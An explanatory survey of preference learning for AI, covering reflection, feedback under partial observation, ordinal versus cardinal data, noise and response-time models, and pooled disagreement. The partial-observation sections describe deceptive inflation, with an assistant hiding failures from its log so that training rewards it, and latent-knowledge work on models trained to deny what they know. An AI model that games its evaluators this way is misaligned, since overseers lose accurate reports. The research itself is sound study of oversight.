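A common proposal is to ask what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. Christiano's lookup table already contains what a person would say after a year of study and discussion, and the proposal is to trust that entry over the others. This avoids the need for a complete theory of mistakes, but trusting that entry over the others is itself a normative assumption.

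It works well for the quiz contestant. With a computer and a free afternoon, a contestant who wanted to keep the money would find the digit and answer correctly, while one who wanted to lose would make sure the answer was wrong. The party guest who eats on impulse might also say, on a calm morning, that the host should have taken the bowl away.

The proposal settles less for the undecided tenant, because someone has to choose what the tenant reads, whom they talk to and when they stop. The tenant might choose the flat by the sea if they first spend a week at the sea, but the other flat if they first spend a week with relatives. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. If the preference forms during reflection, as Kanwal and Tran's evidence suggests it can, different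 ways of reflecting may produce different preferences, none of them mistaken.

Armstrong also worries that a process that routinely discards preferences could arrive at any result. He would keep even the preferences that a person's own reflection overrules, but give them very low weight.

An investigator can vary the order of the arguments to check how much it affects the choice. Three arguments can come in six orders, and different tenants in a group of similar tenants could hear each one. If nearly everyone chooses the sea, the order matters little and the result is a reasonable guide for tenants like them. If the choice depends on the order, the investigator should report both answers and which orders led to each.

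## Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Someone judging an AI system's work may see only part of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. They knew what they wanted, and their only mistake was about what the hand had done.

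### Beliefs as a table of probabilities

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of feedback. A person sees a record, such as a video or a log, and judges how likely each possible course of events is. They then compare records by expected return under those beliefs, with the usual Boltzmann noise.

For example, a delivery app shows "delivered" whether the courier left the parcel at the door or with a neighbour. It shows "at depot" if the customer has to collect it. A customer who sees "delivered" thinks the door and the neighbour are equally likely. The belief matrix B is a table of these probabilities, with a row for each record and a column for each course of events.

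| Record | Door | Neighbour | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delivered" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "At depot" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying G, the list of true returns, by B gives the expected return of each record. Suppose the door is worth 10 to the customer, the neighbour 0 and the depot 3. "Delivered" is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and with β = 1 the customer prefers it to "at depot" 88% of the time.

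If the door is worth 4 and the neighbour 6, "delivered" is still worth 5 and the customer still prefers it 88% of the time. However many comparisons the customer makes, they show only the average of the two values. But the courier should use the door in the first case and the neighbour in the second. A wrong choice leaves the customer worse off by 10 in the first case and by 2 in the second.

The trainee doctor's choices also revealed only an average, because the placement scheme actually sent people to two hospitals at random. Here the average comes from the customer's beliefs, so the customer would still be judging an imagined 50:50 mixture even if the courier used the door every time.

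### What unlimited comparisons determine

The main theorem of Lang and colleagues describes exactly what such feedback leaves open. Suppose a learner knows B and β, and knows how often the person prefers each record to each other record. A return function G̃ fits this information exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ is a realisable return function with BG′ = 0. "Realisable" means that some reward function produces G′ when its rewards are added up over each course of events. The paper calls the set of all such G′ the ambiguity and writes it as ker B ∩ im Γ. Here ker B contains everything that B sends to zero, and im Γ contains everything realisable.

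This follows because the choice probabilities reveal only the differences between the records' expected returns. Adding c raises every expected return equally, and adding G′ changes none of them.

In the parcel example, G′ can be 6 for the door, −6 for the neighbour and 0 for the depot. Adding it to returns of 4, 6 and 3 gives 10, 0 and 3. Any multiple of this G′ also works, so whatever the customer wants, the feedback fits one return function that makes the door the best option and another that makes the neighbour the best.

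If people see everything that happened, each record has only one possible explanation. Unlimited comparisons then determine the returns up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

### Learning how things look

Standard training from human feedback assumes that people see everything, so it treats a comparison of two records as a comparison of the events behind them. It learns how good each course of events looks to the person when given unlimited data. In the parcel example, it gives the door and the neighbour a score of 5 each, so the courier has no reason to prefer either.

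This error does more harm when the system can affect what people see. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant has installed one program on a user's computer and can either stop or try to install a second. If stopping is worth 0 to the user, a successful second installation is worth 10 and a failed one −5. The assistant can also attempt the installation in a way that keeps any failure out of the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −6.

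If the attempt succeeds half the time, it is worth 2.5 with a full log and 2 with an incomplete one. But a user who sees no message about the second program may think the assistant is as likely to have stopped as to have failed without recording the failure. This user values the missing message at −3, so the attempt with an incomplete log appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5, and training favours it.

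The paper uses the term "deceptive inflation" for when a policy looks better while making people overestimate it more. It also describes overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value so that people underestimate it less. For example, a PhD student might spend a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work with their adviser, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong when each course of events always leaves the same record. In that case, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

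An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would judge it correctly on average. For example, a user who knew that the assistant always attempted the installation with an incomplete log would take a missing message as a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues consider this much knowledge unrealistic.

A learner that knows the person's beliefs can avoid treating appearances as facts, but it still faces the ambiguity in the theorem. Accounting for those beliefs can even make the outcome worse. Suppose the door and the neighbour are each worth 5, and a third option that the customer can see clearly is worth 7. A learner that assumes full observation infers 5, 5 and 7 and correctly picks the third option. A learner with the right model might settle on 10, 0 and 7, which fit equally well, and pick the door. So the second learner also needs a cautious rule for choosing when several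 return functions fit.

### Four small experiments

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on a simulated user whose beliefs they knew. They gave the learners the user's exact choice probabilities, which ruled out sampling error, and then computed the best policy for each learned reward function.

The first task was the installation described above. In the second task, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the user can't tell it from stopping. A success is worth 5 and a visible failure −1. The assistant can prove a success with a detailed log, but the user finds the log tedious, so a logged success is worth 4.

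| Task and chance of success | User's belief on seeing no message | Best action | Learned when assuming full observation | Learned when modelling observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task, 50% | 50% unrecorded failure | Try, full log | Try, incomplete log | Try, incomplete log |
| First task, 10% | 90% unrecorded failure | Stop | Try, full log | Stop |
| Second task, 50% | 90% success | Try, normal log | Stop | Try, normal log |
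| Second task, 50% | 10% success | Try, normal log | Try, detailed log | Try, normal log |

Modelling observation produced the best action in three of the four cases. It failed in the first because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant would have recorded a failure, so the learner can infer only the average value of these two kinds of success from the user's feedback. If the user thinks them equally likely, the feedback is as consistent with values of 11 for success with the incomplete log and 9 with the full log as it is with 10 for both. Under the values 11 and 9, the attempt seems to be worth 2.5 with the incomplete log and 2 with the full one, so the learner makes the wrong choice.

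The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. Only the second task shows the method working reliably.

The second task has no ambiguity because the same steps appear in several logs and must have the same reward in each. Stopping after the first installation looks like a success, but the learner can infer its value from other logs, such as those in which the assistant stops at once or fails visibly. Once it knows that stopping is worth 0, it can work out the value of a success. If the user is 90% sure that a missing message means success and values the missing message at 4.5, a success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.

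### Errors in the assumed beliefs

In practice, a learner knows people's beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with. If the error in B has size ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the value of any policy is at most

ρ × ‖G‖ × K,

where ‖G‖ is the overall size of the true returns and K depends only on B. Halving the error in the assumed beliefs halves the bound.

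How small ρ has to be depends on how informative the records are. Suppose the delivery app now shows either "at door" or "with neighbour" but is sometimes wrong, and the customer thinks each message is right with probability q. If delivery to the door is worth 3 more than delivery to the neighbour, the expected returns of the two messages differ by 3 × (2q − 1).

With q = 0.9, this difference is 2.4. A learner that assumes q = 0.89 infers that the door is worth 3.1 more, which is nearly right. With q = 0.51, the difference is only 0.06. A learner that assumes 0.52 infers that the door is worth 1.5 more, and one that assumes 0.49 infers that the neighbour is worth 3 more. In the paper's bound for cases like this, K is about 3 when q = 0.9 and 5,000 when q = 0.51. Both errors at q = 0.51 are too large for the theorem to apply.

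When there is ambiguity, as with the "delivered" message, the theorem guarantees nothing. The learner also can't safely infer people's beliefs from the same feedback, because low ratings may come from pessimistic beliefs or from dislike of what actually happened. This is another form of the unknown-planner problem.

### Evaluators who think in features

Lang and Forré assume that people judge work by its features, because nobody assigns a probability to every possible course of events in a long computer session. Each feature has a true strength in a piece of work, and the person has a belief about that strength. Their rating is the sum of the believed strengths, each weighted by how much they like the feature. The learner has to find these weights.

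One of their examples is a reviewer who rates computer code by four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The reviewer doesn't notice a security flaw in a valid block of code. If they notice no security flaws in any other block either, their ratings contain no information about such flaws, and even a return function that rewards security flaws fits the ratings.

Adding one block whose flaw the reviewer does notice removes the ambiguity. Suppose validity is worth 3 and a flaw −10. The reviewer rates the first block 3 and the new block −7, so the learner can infer both weights and that the first block should also have been rated −7. This works only if the learner correctly models which flaw the reviewer noticed. A learner that assumed the reviewer had noticed both would have two blocks with the same features but different ratings.

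In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible piece of work are a weighted sum of the features the reviewer believed were in the examples. Reviewers can therefore misjudge some work, but they have to recognise each kind of flaw at least sometimes. If they never notice a certain kind, more ratings from them won't show how much they would mind it.

The reviewer has the whole code and may miss the flaw only through lack of time or skill. The reviewer's computation is limited, like that of the quiz contestant who couldn't work out the digit of pi. More computation can help if it changes what the reviewer notices before giving feedback. Lang and Forré cite a 2022 study in which critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

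The learner also doesn't need an exact model of the reviewer. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use another model that covers the true one, meaning the covering model can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model can. If the covering model has no ambiguity, any weights that reproduce the feedback give the correct returns. But a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so a model flexible enough to cover the reviewer may fit the same feedback with more than one set of returns.

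One proposal is to build a covering model from a capable language model, using its internal activity as the list of features. One version would read the complete work. A second is meant to understand the work only as well as the reviewer does, either because it is prompted to think like a typical evaluator or because it comes from an earlier stage of training. The learner would use the second version to fit the feature weights to the reviewer's feedback, then apply those weights using the first.

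Lang and Forré did not test this proposal, and they call imitating the reviewer's understanding its most speculative part. A language model can predict what a person would say while internally representing things that person missed. If the second version represents a flaw that the reviewer missed, the learner will again treat the reviewer's rating as an opinion about that flaw.

### Showing people more

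A more direct remedy is to let people see everything in some cases. Suppose the delivery company tells some customers where the courier left the parcel before asking for their comparison. If the door is worth 4, they prefer it to the depot 73% of the time, and if it is worth 10, they do so 99.9% of the time. The company can then work out the neighbour's value from the average of 5, without anyone having to evaluate a delivery to the neighbour.

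Full observation is often expensive. Lang and colleagues suggest combining some fully observed evaluations with many cheaper partial ones, and point to work by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose on how to balance the two. The fully observed cases have to include the outcomes that are ambiguous, so detailed inspections of parcels at the depot would not help with the choice between the door and the neighbour.

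Changing people's beliefs can also be enough. If the company truthfully tells customers that 60% of delivered parcels go to the door, "delivered" is worth 6 to a customer with values of 10 and 0, and 4.8 to one with values of 4 and 6. The first prefers it to the depot 95% of the time, and the second 86% of the time. Together with the earlier comparisons, these percentages determine both values, as long as the customers believe the company.

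### Asking the system what happened

A system may have information about its work that people lack. The courier's planning system, for example, may record where each parcel went. If it truthfully reported this to the customer and the customer believed it, "delivered" would no longer be ambiguous, and the customer's feedback would be as informative as if they had observed everything.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains their distinction between two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" reports what the system internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

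Suppose developers train the planning system to answer questions about deliveries where customers had correctly worked out what happened. The truthful reporter and the human simulator give the same answers in all these cases, so adding more such cases cannot show which one the training produced. If the training data also include cases where customers were wrong and nobody noticed, the human simulator fits the data better than the truthful reporter. The developers therefore have their own identification problem, about the system's answers rather than the customer's preferences.

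*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then asking it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. The ideal evaluator never takes part in training, so the method relies on the model extrapolating correctly.

Other researchers look for the information inside the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which simple linear measurements of a model's internal activity recovered correct answers even when its output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was incorrect or evasive. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues found in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) that looking inside is not always necessary. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Their most effective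 methods had the model continue from an opening that the researchers had written.

These results show that models often contain information that their answers leave out. But researchers can test methods for extracting this information only on questions with known answers, while developers most need the methods for questions whose answers nobody knows. A method that passes the tests may be extracting either what the model represents as true or its prediction of what people would conclude.

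Lang and colleagues add that the system's concepts may not match a person's, so even an honest report needs translating into terms the person understands. An undetected false report could be worse than no report. If the system reports that a parcel is at the door when it is with the neighbour, a customer who believes the report will give feedback about leaving the parcel at the door, and the learner will use that feedback to infer how much the customer likes having parcels left with the neighbour.

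## Rankings that leave out how much people care

Suppose a person sees everything that happened and honestly says which of two outcomes is better. These answers are ordinal data, which give the order of the outcomes but not the size of the difference between them. Cardinal data give both. Ordinal data are enough for choosing the best option in each case separately, but they can fail when a system has to do worse in one case to do better in another.

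### A trade-off between two prompts

A developer has to choose between two versions of a chatbot, policy 1 and policy 2, which differ only in their responses to two equally common prompts. The first prompt asks for help with a cover letter. The user prefers policy 1's response, and the difference is worth 1 to them. The second asks about a medicine, and the user prefers policy 2's response. That difference might be worth 3, if policy 1 gets the dose wrong, or 0.2, if policy 1 is slightly wordy.

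If the second difference is worth 3, policy 2 is better overall by 2. If it is worth 0.2, policy 1 is better by 0.8. The user ranks the responses to each prompt the same way in both cases, so a developer who has only the rankings can't tell which policy to release.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, turn this problem into a theorem. No algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons between responses to the same prompt can output the most preferred policy for every possible preference and every set of available policies. The proof has three steps:

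1. Make two policies available, each with the better response to one of two prompts.
2. Take two preferences that agree on the better response to every prompt but weigh the prompts differently, so that they disagree on the better policy.
3. Both preferences produce the same ordinal data, so the algorithm outputs the same policy for both. Under one of them, that policy is the worse one.

The proof involves only one person, so disagreement between people doesn't cause the failure. The proof also relies on the set of policies being limited. If the developer could combine policy 1's cover letter with policy 2's medical answer, the rankings would be enough.

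Training a neural network rarely allows such a free combination, because a change that improves one response can affect others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average error fell, but the error on 27% of the comparisons was higher at the end than at the start. Some of these increases may have been avoidable, but training made trade-offs without any data on which increases mattered.

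### Choosing between abilities

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows how much value a simplified language model can lose in this way. The model has a fixed set of abilities from its initial training, and further training changes only which ability it uses for which prompt. The model sorts prompts into a limited number of internal categories, then picks an ability for each category, possibly at random. The trainer has unlimited computation and a perfect ranking of every ability's response to every prompt.

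The theorem applies to any such model and any training method that uses only the rankings. For some preferences, the best model that training could have produced outperforms the one it does produce by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of abilities.

A model with 100 abilities and a single category shows how the proof works. The prompts fall into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite ability. The trainer sees all of this in the rankings and chooses some mixture of abilities. Since the ten favourites make up at most 100% of the mixture, the model uses at least one of them 10% of the time or less.

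Suppose this neglected ability is worth 1 on the prompts in its own group, where every other ability is worth nothing. On all other prompts, every ability is worth 0.01, apart from tiny differences that produce the rankings. Always using the neglected ability would be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 per prompt. The trained model gets at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, less than a fifth as much. With 10,000 abilities and 100 groups, it gets less than a fiftieth as much.

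This result depends on the model being unable to tell the groups apart. If it could, it would use each group's favourite ability, and the rankings would be enough. Zhao and colleagues prove that when there are far more prompts than abilities and categories, there is always a way to distribute the prompts so that each category contains nearly the same mix of groups. But their general bound becomes trivial as the number of categories approaches the number of prompts. A larger model could therefore avoid some trade-offs without learning anything about how much people care. More computation helps in this way, but it can't remove trade-offs that come from outside the model, such as a fixed budget.

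The result is also a worst case. The proof scatters prompts regardless of their content, but real prompts with similar needs often look alike, so a real model may be able to tell prompts with different needs apart.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the problem still affects how models learn to reason. Rechecking earlier steps wastes time on most problems but prevents serious errors on a few. Suppose rechecking lowers the value of the result by 1 point on each of 90 problems and raises it by 20 points on each of ten others. Rechecking then loses 90 of 100 comparisons, even though it adds 110 points in total.

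To test this, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one that backtracked and one that didn't. A language model standing in for a human judge preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. This is limited evidence, since no people took part and the test left out cases where backtracking corrects a wrong answer.

A little cardinal data would help a lot in this model. A result from voting theory implies that asking some questions about actual values keeps the loss within a constant factor. The number of questions needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of abilities, so going from 100 abilities to 10,000 multiplies it by four.

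### Mistakes as a measure of strength

The main reply to these theorems is that real people are inconsistent, and their inconsistency shows how much they care. Under the Boltzmann model of comparisons, which researchers usually call the Bradley-Terry model here, a 73% choice rate means a difference of 1 when β = 1. In the chatbot example, the user would pick policy 2's medical answer 95% of the time if the difference is worth 3, and 55% of the time if it is worth 0.2. The developer could then learn which policy to release by repeating the question.

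Skalse and colleagues work out what an investigator can learn from unlimited comparisons, with and without this noise. They assume the investigator knows β and the discount factor.

| Unlimited comparisons | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy, between any two stretches of behaviour | Changes to steps that can't happen |
| Noisy, between complete courses of events | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to steps that nobody can reach |
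| Noiseless, between complete courses of events | All of the changes in the row above, positive scaling, and possibly others |
| Noiseless, between gambles over complete courses of events | The same shaping and unreachable steps, and positive scaling, but no others |

The shaping in the table does not affect the choice of policy, because it adds the same constant to every complete course of events. Surprisingly, noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times.

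A different form of noise can reverse a decision between two policies. Suppose the person picks policy 1's response 99.9% of the time on one prompt, and policy 2's response 73% of the time on each of six others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, policy 1 gains 6.9 on the first prompt and loses 6 × 1 = 6 on the others, so it is better. If the noise instead follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same percentages imply a gain of 3.1 and a loss of 6 × 0.61 = 3.7, so policy 2 is better.

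Zhao and colleagues prove that some kinds of noise leave the problem unsolved even if the trainer knows the exact form of the noise. In one version of the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the first of two responses, worth u₁ and u₂, with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂). The person then picks the first response 75% of the time whether the two are worth 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.009 and 0.003. The trainer can learn only the ratios within a prompt from these rates, and so can't tell that one prompt matters a hundred times as much as another. The worst-case loss in this version grows in proportion to the number of abilities, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't apply to the usual exponential form, for which Zhao and colleagues accept that comparisons can be enough.

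### When nobody knows the form of the noise

Comparisons among three responses to the same prompt provide some evidence about the noise. Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the person will pick A over C 88% of the time, and the normal model predicts 89%. With thousands of answers, an investigator could tell which prediction is right.

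Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses the same additivity to train policies without specifying the noise. If a single unknown noise rule applies to every prompt, sufficiently varied comparisons determine the rewards except for a scale shared by all prompts and a constant for each prompt. The scale and constants don't change which policy is best when the developer fixes how far the policy may move from the original model.

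In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, DPO did well when the noise matched the Bradley-Terry model but got worse as the noise departed from that model. The best of three methods that Kallus proposes did well throughout. A small experiment with a language model showed a similar pattern, although a different one of the three methods was the most reliable. That experiment used a reward model in place of people and applied the same noise rule to every prompt.

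Real people may answer some prompts more carefully than others. Kallus notes that if the noise can differ from case to case, and the investigator assumes only that people pick the better response more often than not, the data generally determine which response is better but not by how much. In the chatbot example, a difference of 3 with β = 1 and a difference of 0.2 with β = 15 both produce a 95% choice rate, so the developer again has only the rankings.

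Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everyone would pick a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and almost everyone would pick accurate health information over dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, but the second difference is far more important. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, so a developer has to estimate the choice rate for a pair from similar pairs. More data would fix this limit, but would not show whether people were equally careful about spelling and health.

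### Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour

Even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the way an investigator sets up the comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined, no matter how many comparisons people make. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes three situations in which this happens when people compare short stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each.

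In the first, people make no mistakes and actions have uncertain results. A safe action is worth 0, while a risky one loses 10 half the time and wins the other half. The risky action averages 0.5 if a win is worth 11, and −0.5 if a win is worth 9. In both cases, people rank a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss. The trade-off here is between good and bad luck rather than between two prompts.

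In the second, a task can end early, so adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy, as with the party guest who can leave. But if the two stretches in each comparison have the same length, their totals change by the same amount and people's choices stay the same, with or without noise. Comparing stretches of different lengths would reveal the added constant, which is one reason the first row of the table leaves so little undetermined.

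In the third situation, each stretch is a single step, as in most training of language models on comparisons. A discount factor affects only later steps, so these comparisons contain no information about it. An investigator who doesn't know the discount factor may choose the wrong policy for a task with several steps.

Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which people prefer the stretch with less regret. They prove that unlimited comparisons then determine the set of optimal policies, even without noise. If a win is worth 11, for example, people prefer the risky action to the safe one even when they see it lose. This works because people have already weighed the possible results when they compare, so the model requires them to know which action is best.

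In tests with a simple delivery game, the regret model predicted people's answers better than the model based on total reward. Researchers can influence which model fits. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which changing only the wording of the question brought people's answers closer to the intended model. Rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

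### Asking about gambles and money

An ordinal question can reveal how much a person cares if it asks them to make the trade-off. The developer could ask the chatbot user to choose between a certain improvement to the cover letter, worth 1, and a 50% chance of the better medical answer. The gamble is worth 1.5 if the medical improvement is worth 3, but only 0.1 if the improvement is worth 0.2, so the user's choice identifies the better policy. For this reason, comparisons of gambles leave only harmless changes in the table above, and Amin and Singh used gambles to measure rewards. The method assumes that people judge gambles by their average value, which they don't always do.

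Whitfill and Slocum instead ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, which gives the same unit for every prompt. With unlimited answers, fitting a reward function to these amounts identifies the best available policy, if each extra pound is worth the same to the person no matter how much they have already spent.

The amounts don't have to be exactly right, since the best policy stays the same if someone exaggerates all of them threefold. But if they exaggerate only for medical questions, perhaps because a low figure would look irresponsible, the developer will give those questions too much weight. This is a risk because nobody had to pay the amounts they stated.

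Whitfill and Slocum collected such amounts from five labellers for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The labellers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than ranking. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on rankings with the Bradley-Terry assumption. The amounts therefore follow a pattern that the rankings don't capture, but they may not measure how much people care.

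They also argue against the Bradley-Terry model on the grounds that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weak, because the model describes the noise in repeated answers to one question, not how much the differences vary between questions.

Their best test compares predictions with people's choices between two whole policies, which differed on only three prompts so that labellers could judge each as a whole. A variant of DPO that used the stated amounts favoured a policy that the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. Rankings were therefore usually enough here, but the amounts helped in most of those 48 cases.

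The two methods also gave different results when used to train a full language model. On new prompts, the model trained with the stated amounts favoured the preferred response 52% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary DPO, which doesn't use them. When prompts were weighted by the stated amounts, the figures were 57% and 53%. Ordinary DPO did better on differences of style, 67% to 56%. We would expect this pattern if the amounts shift training towards the prompts that people care about most.

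### Ratings and response times

Ratings are easier to collect, but the same scale can mean different things on different prompts. A user might give 100 to a perfect cover letter and to a perfect medical answer, and 0 to a terrible version of either. A 30-point gap then matters much more to the user for the medical answer. Such ratings could be cardinal within each prompt and still not show how much quality the user would give up on one prompt to gain some on another.

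In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 participants talked to four chatbots, then ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The subscription question leaves participants to weigh a chatbot's good responses against its bad ones. Sessions averaged 52 minutes, so collecting both ordinal and cardinal data is practical. Simulated users reproduced the overall order of the chatbots, but they predicted individual judgements much less well than people's own consistency would allow. Kirk and colleagues also warn that people rewarded flattery in these short tests, so a strong preference in the moment may not match what is good for the person later.

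Simpler labels for strength have helped less. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which people marked each preference between two texts as "slight" or "clear". Adding these labels improved a reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The benchmark tests whether the model can identify better responses, so it may miss improvements in how the model handles trade-offs.

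Response times cost nothing to record, and people tend to decide faster when they care more. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard model from psychology, the drift-diffusion model. Evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward difference r, with random noise, until it reaches a barrier on one side or the other. With the barriers at 1 and −1,

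r = (average choice) / (average decision time),

where a choice counts as 1 for the first option and −1 for the second.

Response times reduce the number of answers needed to measure large differences. A person picks the better option 99.8% of the time if r is 3 and 99.995% of the time if r is 5, so telling these apart from choices alone takes about a thousand answers. The average decision times are 0.33 and 0.20, which a few dozen answers would distinguish. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are linear in known features, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error with response times grows much more slowly.

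Response times can also supply information that choices lack. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that have to infer a new person's rewards from a few examples, without further training. It proves that choices alone are not always enough to infer those rewards, and that adding response times solves the problem under the drift-diffusion model.

In the chatbot example, a user might pick policy 2's medical answer 95% of the time because the difference between the answers is worth 3 to them and they decide quickly, or because it is worth 0.2 and they demand much more evidence before deciding. In the drift-diffusion model, the second kind of user takes about 225 times as long, so the developer can use response times to tell the two apart.

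This requires the random noise in people's thinking to be equally strong for every prompt. If the noise can vary between prompts, the size of the reward difference is again unknown, because multiplying the difference, the barriers and the noise by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times. Reading time also complicates the estimate, because it adds to the recorded time and depends on the text.

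Evidence from real text comparisons is discouraging so far. In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a method using response times matched the standard method with 61% to 83% as much data. In the real dataset, response times were not a useful signal of preference strength, possibly because the labellers were also answering other questions during the time recorded. Agreement between four labellers worked better, raising the benchmark score by 3.0 points. But agreement measures how many people share a preference, not how much they care, so four people who care very little about a spelling mistake can still agree completely.

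## Comparisons pooled from people who disagree

Comparison datasets usually merge answers from many people, often without recording who gave which answer. Merging the answers loses information, and asking more people doesn't recover it.

Suppose a host will order one dish for a large party and asks the guests to compare three options, A, B and C. All the guests know what they want and answer without mistakes.

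| Population | Half the guests | The other half | Dish nobody ranks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A over B over C | C over B over A | B |
| Y | B over A over C | C over A over B | A |

Every vote between two dishes is 50-50 in both populations, so a host who has only the totals can't tell X from Y. Suppose guests value their favourite at 10, their second choice at 8 and their last choice at 0. In X, B is worth 8 to everyone, while A and C average 5. In Y, A is worth 8 to everyone and B averages 5. A third population, with C in the middle, also produces 50-50 votes. Any rule the host uses will pick the right dish no more than a third of the time in at least one of the three populations, and a wrong pick is worth an average of 3 less per guest than the right one.

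Two linked answers from each guest are enough to tell X from Y. The host asks every guest to choose between A and B and between B and C, and keeps each guest's two answers together. In X, every guest picks B exactly once, while in Y, half the guests pick B both times and half never pick it. The third population gives the same pattern as Y, so the host needs a third linked answer, between A and C, to tell those two apart. Guests who picked B both times then choose A in Y and C in the third population. The host has to record which answers came from the same person, but doesn't need anyone's name.

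Even complete rankings omit how much each guest cares. If second choices were worth only 2, the host in X should order A or C.

### What an even vote can mean

An even split between dishes A and B has at least three possible explanations. Every guest may waver, picking each dish half the time. Half the guests may always want A and the other half always want B. Or no guest may have a preference, but the form makes them pick one. If the guests are firmly divided, a host who can afford two dishes should order both, but if they have no preference, they would be happy with either.

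Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous answers determine only the overall lean towards one option. Asking the same people twice adds a measure of lasting disagreement, τ, through the formula

(how often two different people disagree) − (how often one person's two answers disagree) = τ/2.

If all the guests waver, both rates are 50% and τ is 0. If the guests are firmly divided, two different guests disagree half the time but no guest disagrees with themselves, so τ is 1. Guests who have no preference and toss a coin each time look the same as guests who waver. The host has to add a "no preference" box to the form to tell the two apart.

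The formula assumes that people answer the second time without relying on their first answer. A guest who chose by tossing a coin, then remembered that choice and repeated it, would appear to have a firm preference.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include who gave the answer, the day of the week, and the instructions that labellers were following.

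In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information has a utility of −1 for the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it slightly annoying, and 20 for everyone else. Its average utility is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so including it is better than leaving it out. But under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, high-income users choose to see it 27% of the time and low-income users almost always do. Including the information therefore wins only 42% of comparisons, and the reward model learns that users would rather not see it.

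The same 42% would result if all users were alike and each disliked the information by 0.34, in which case the company should leave it out. With one person, an investigator who knows the form of the noise can calculate the size of a preference from the choice rate. That calculation fails here because the 42% combines two very different choice rates.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning in effect applies a voting rule called the Borda count. With m options, the Borda count of option a is

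BC(a) = (1/m) × (the sum of p(a, b) over all options b),

where p(a, b) is the share of answers that prefer a to b, and p(a, a) is ½. If the dataset compares all pairs equally often and is unlimited, the learned rewards put the options in order of their Borda counts. This happens because the fitting procedure adjusts the rewards until each option's predicted overall win rate matches its real one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. In populations X and Y, every dish has a Borda count of ½, so the reward model scores all three equally.

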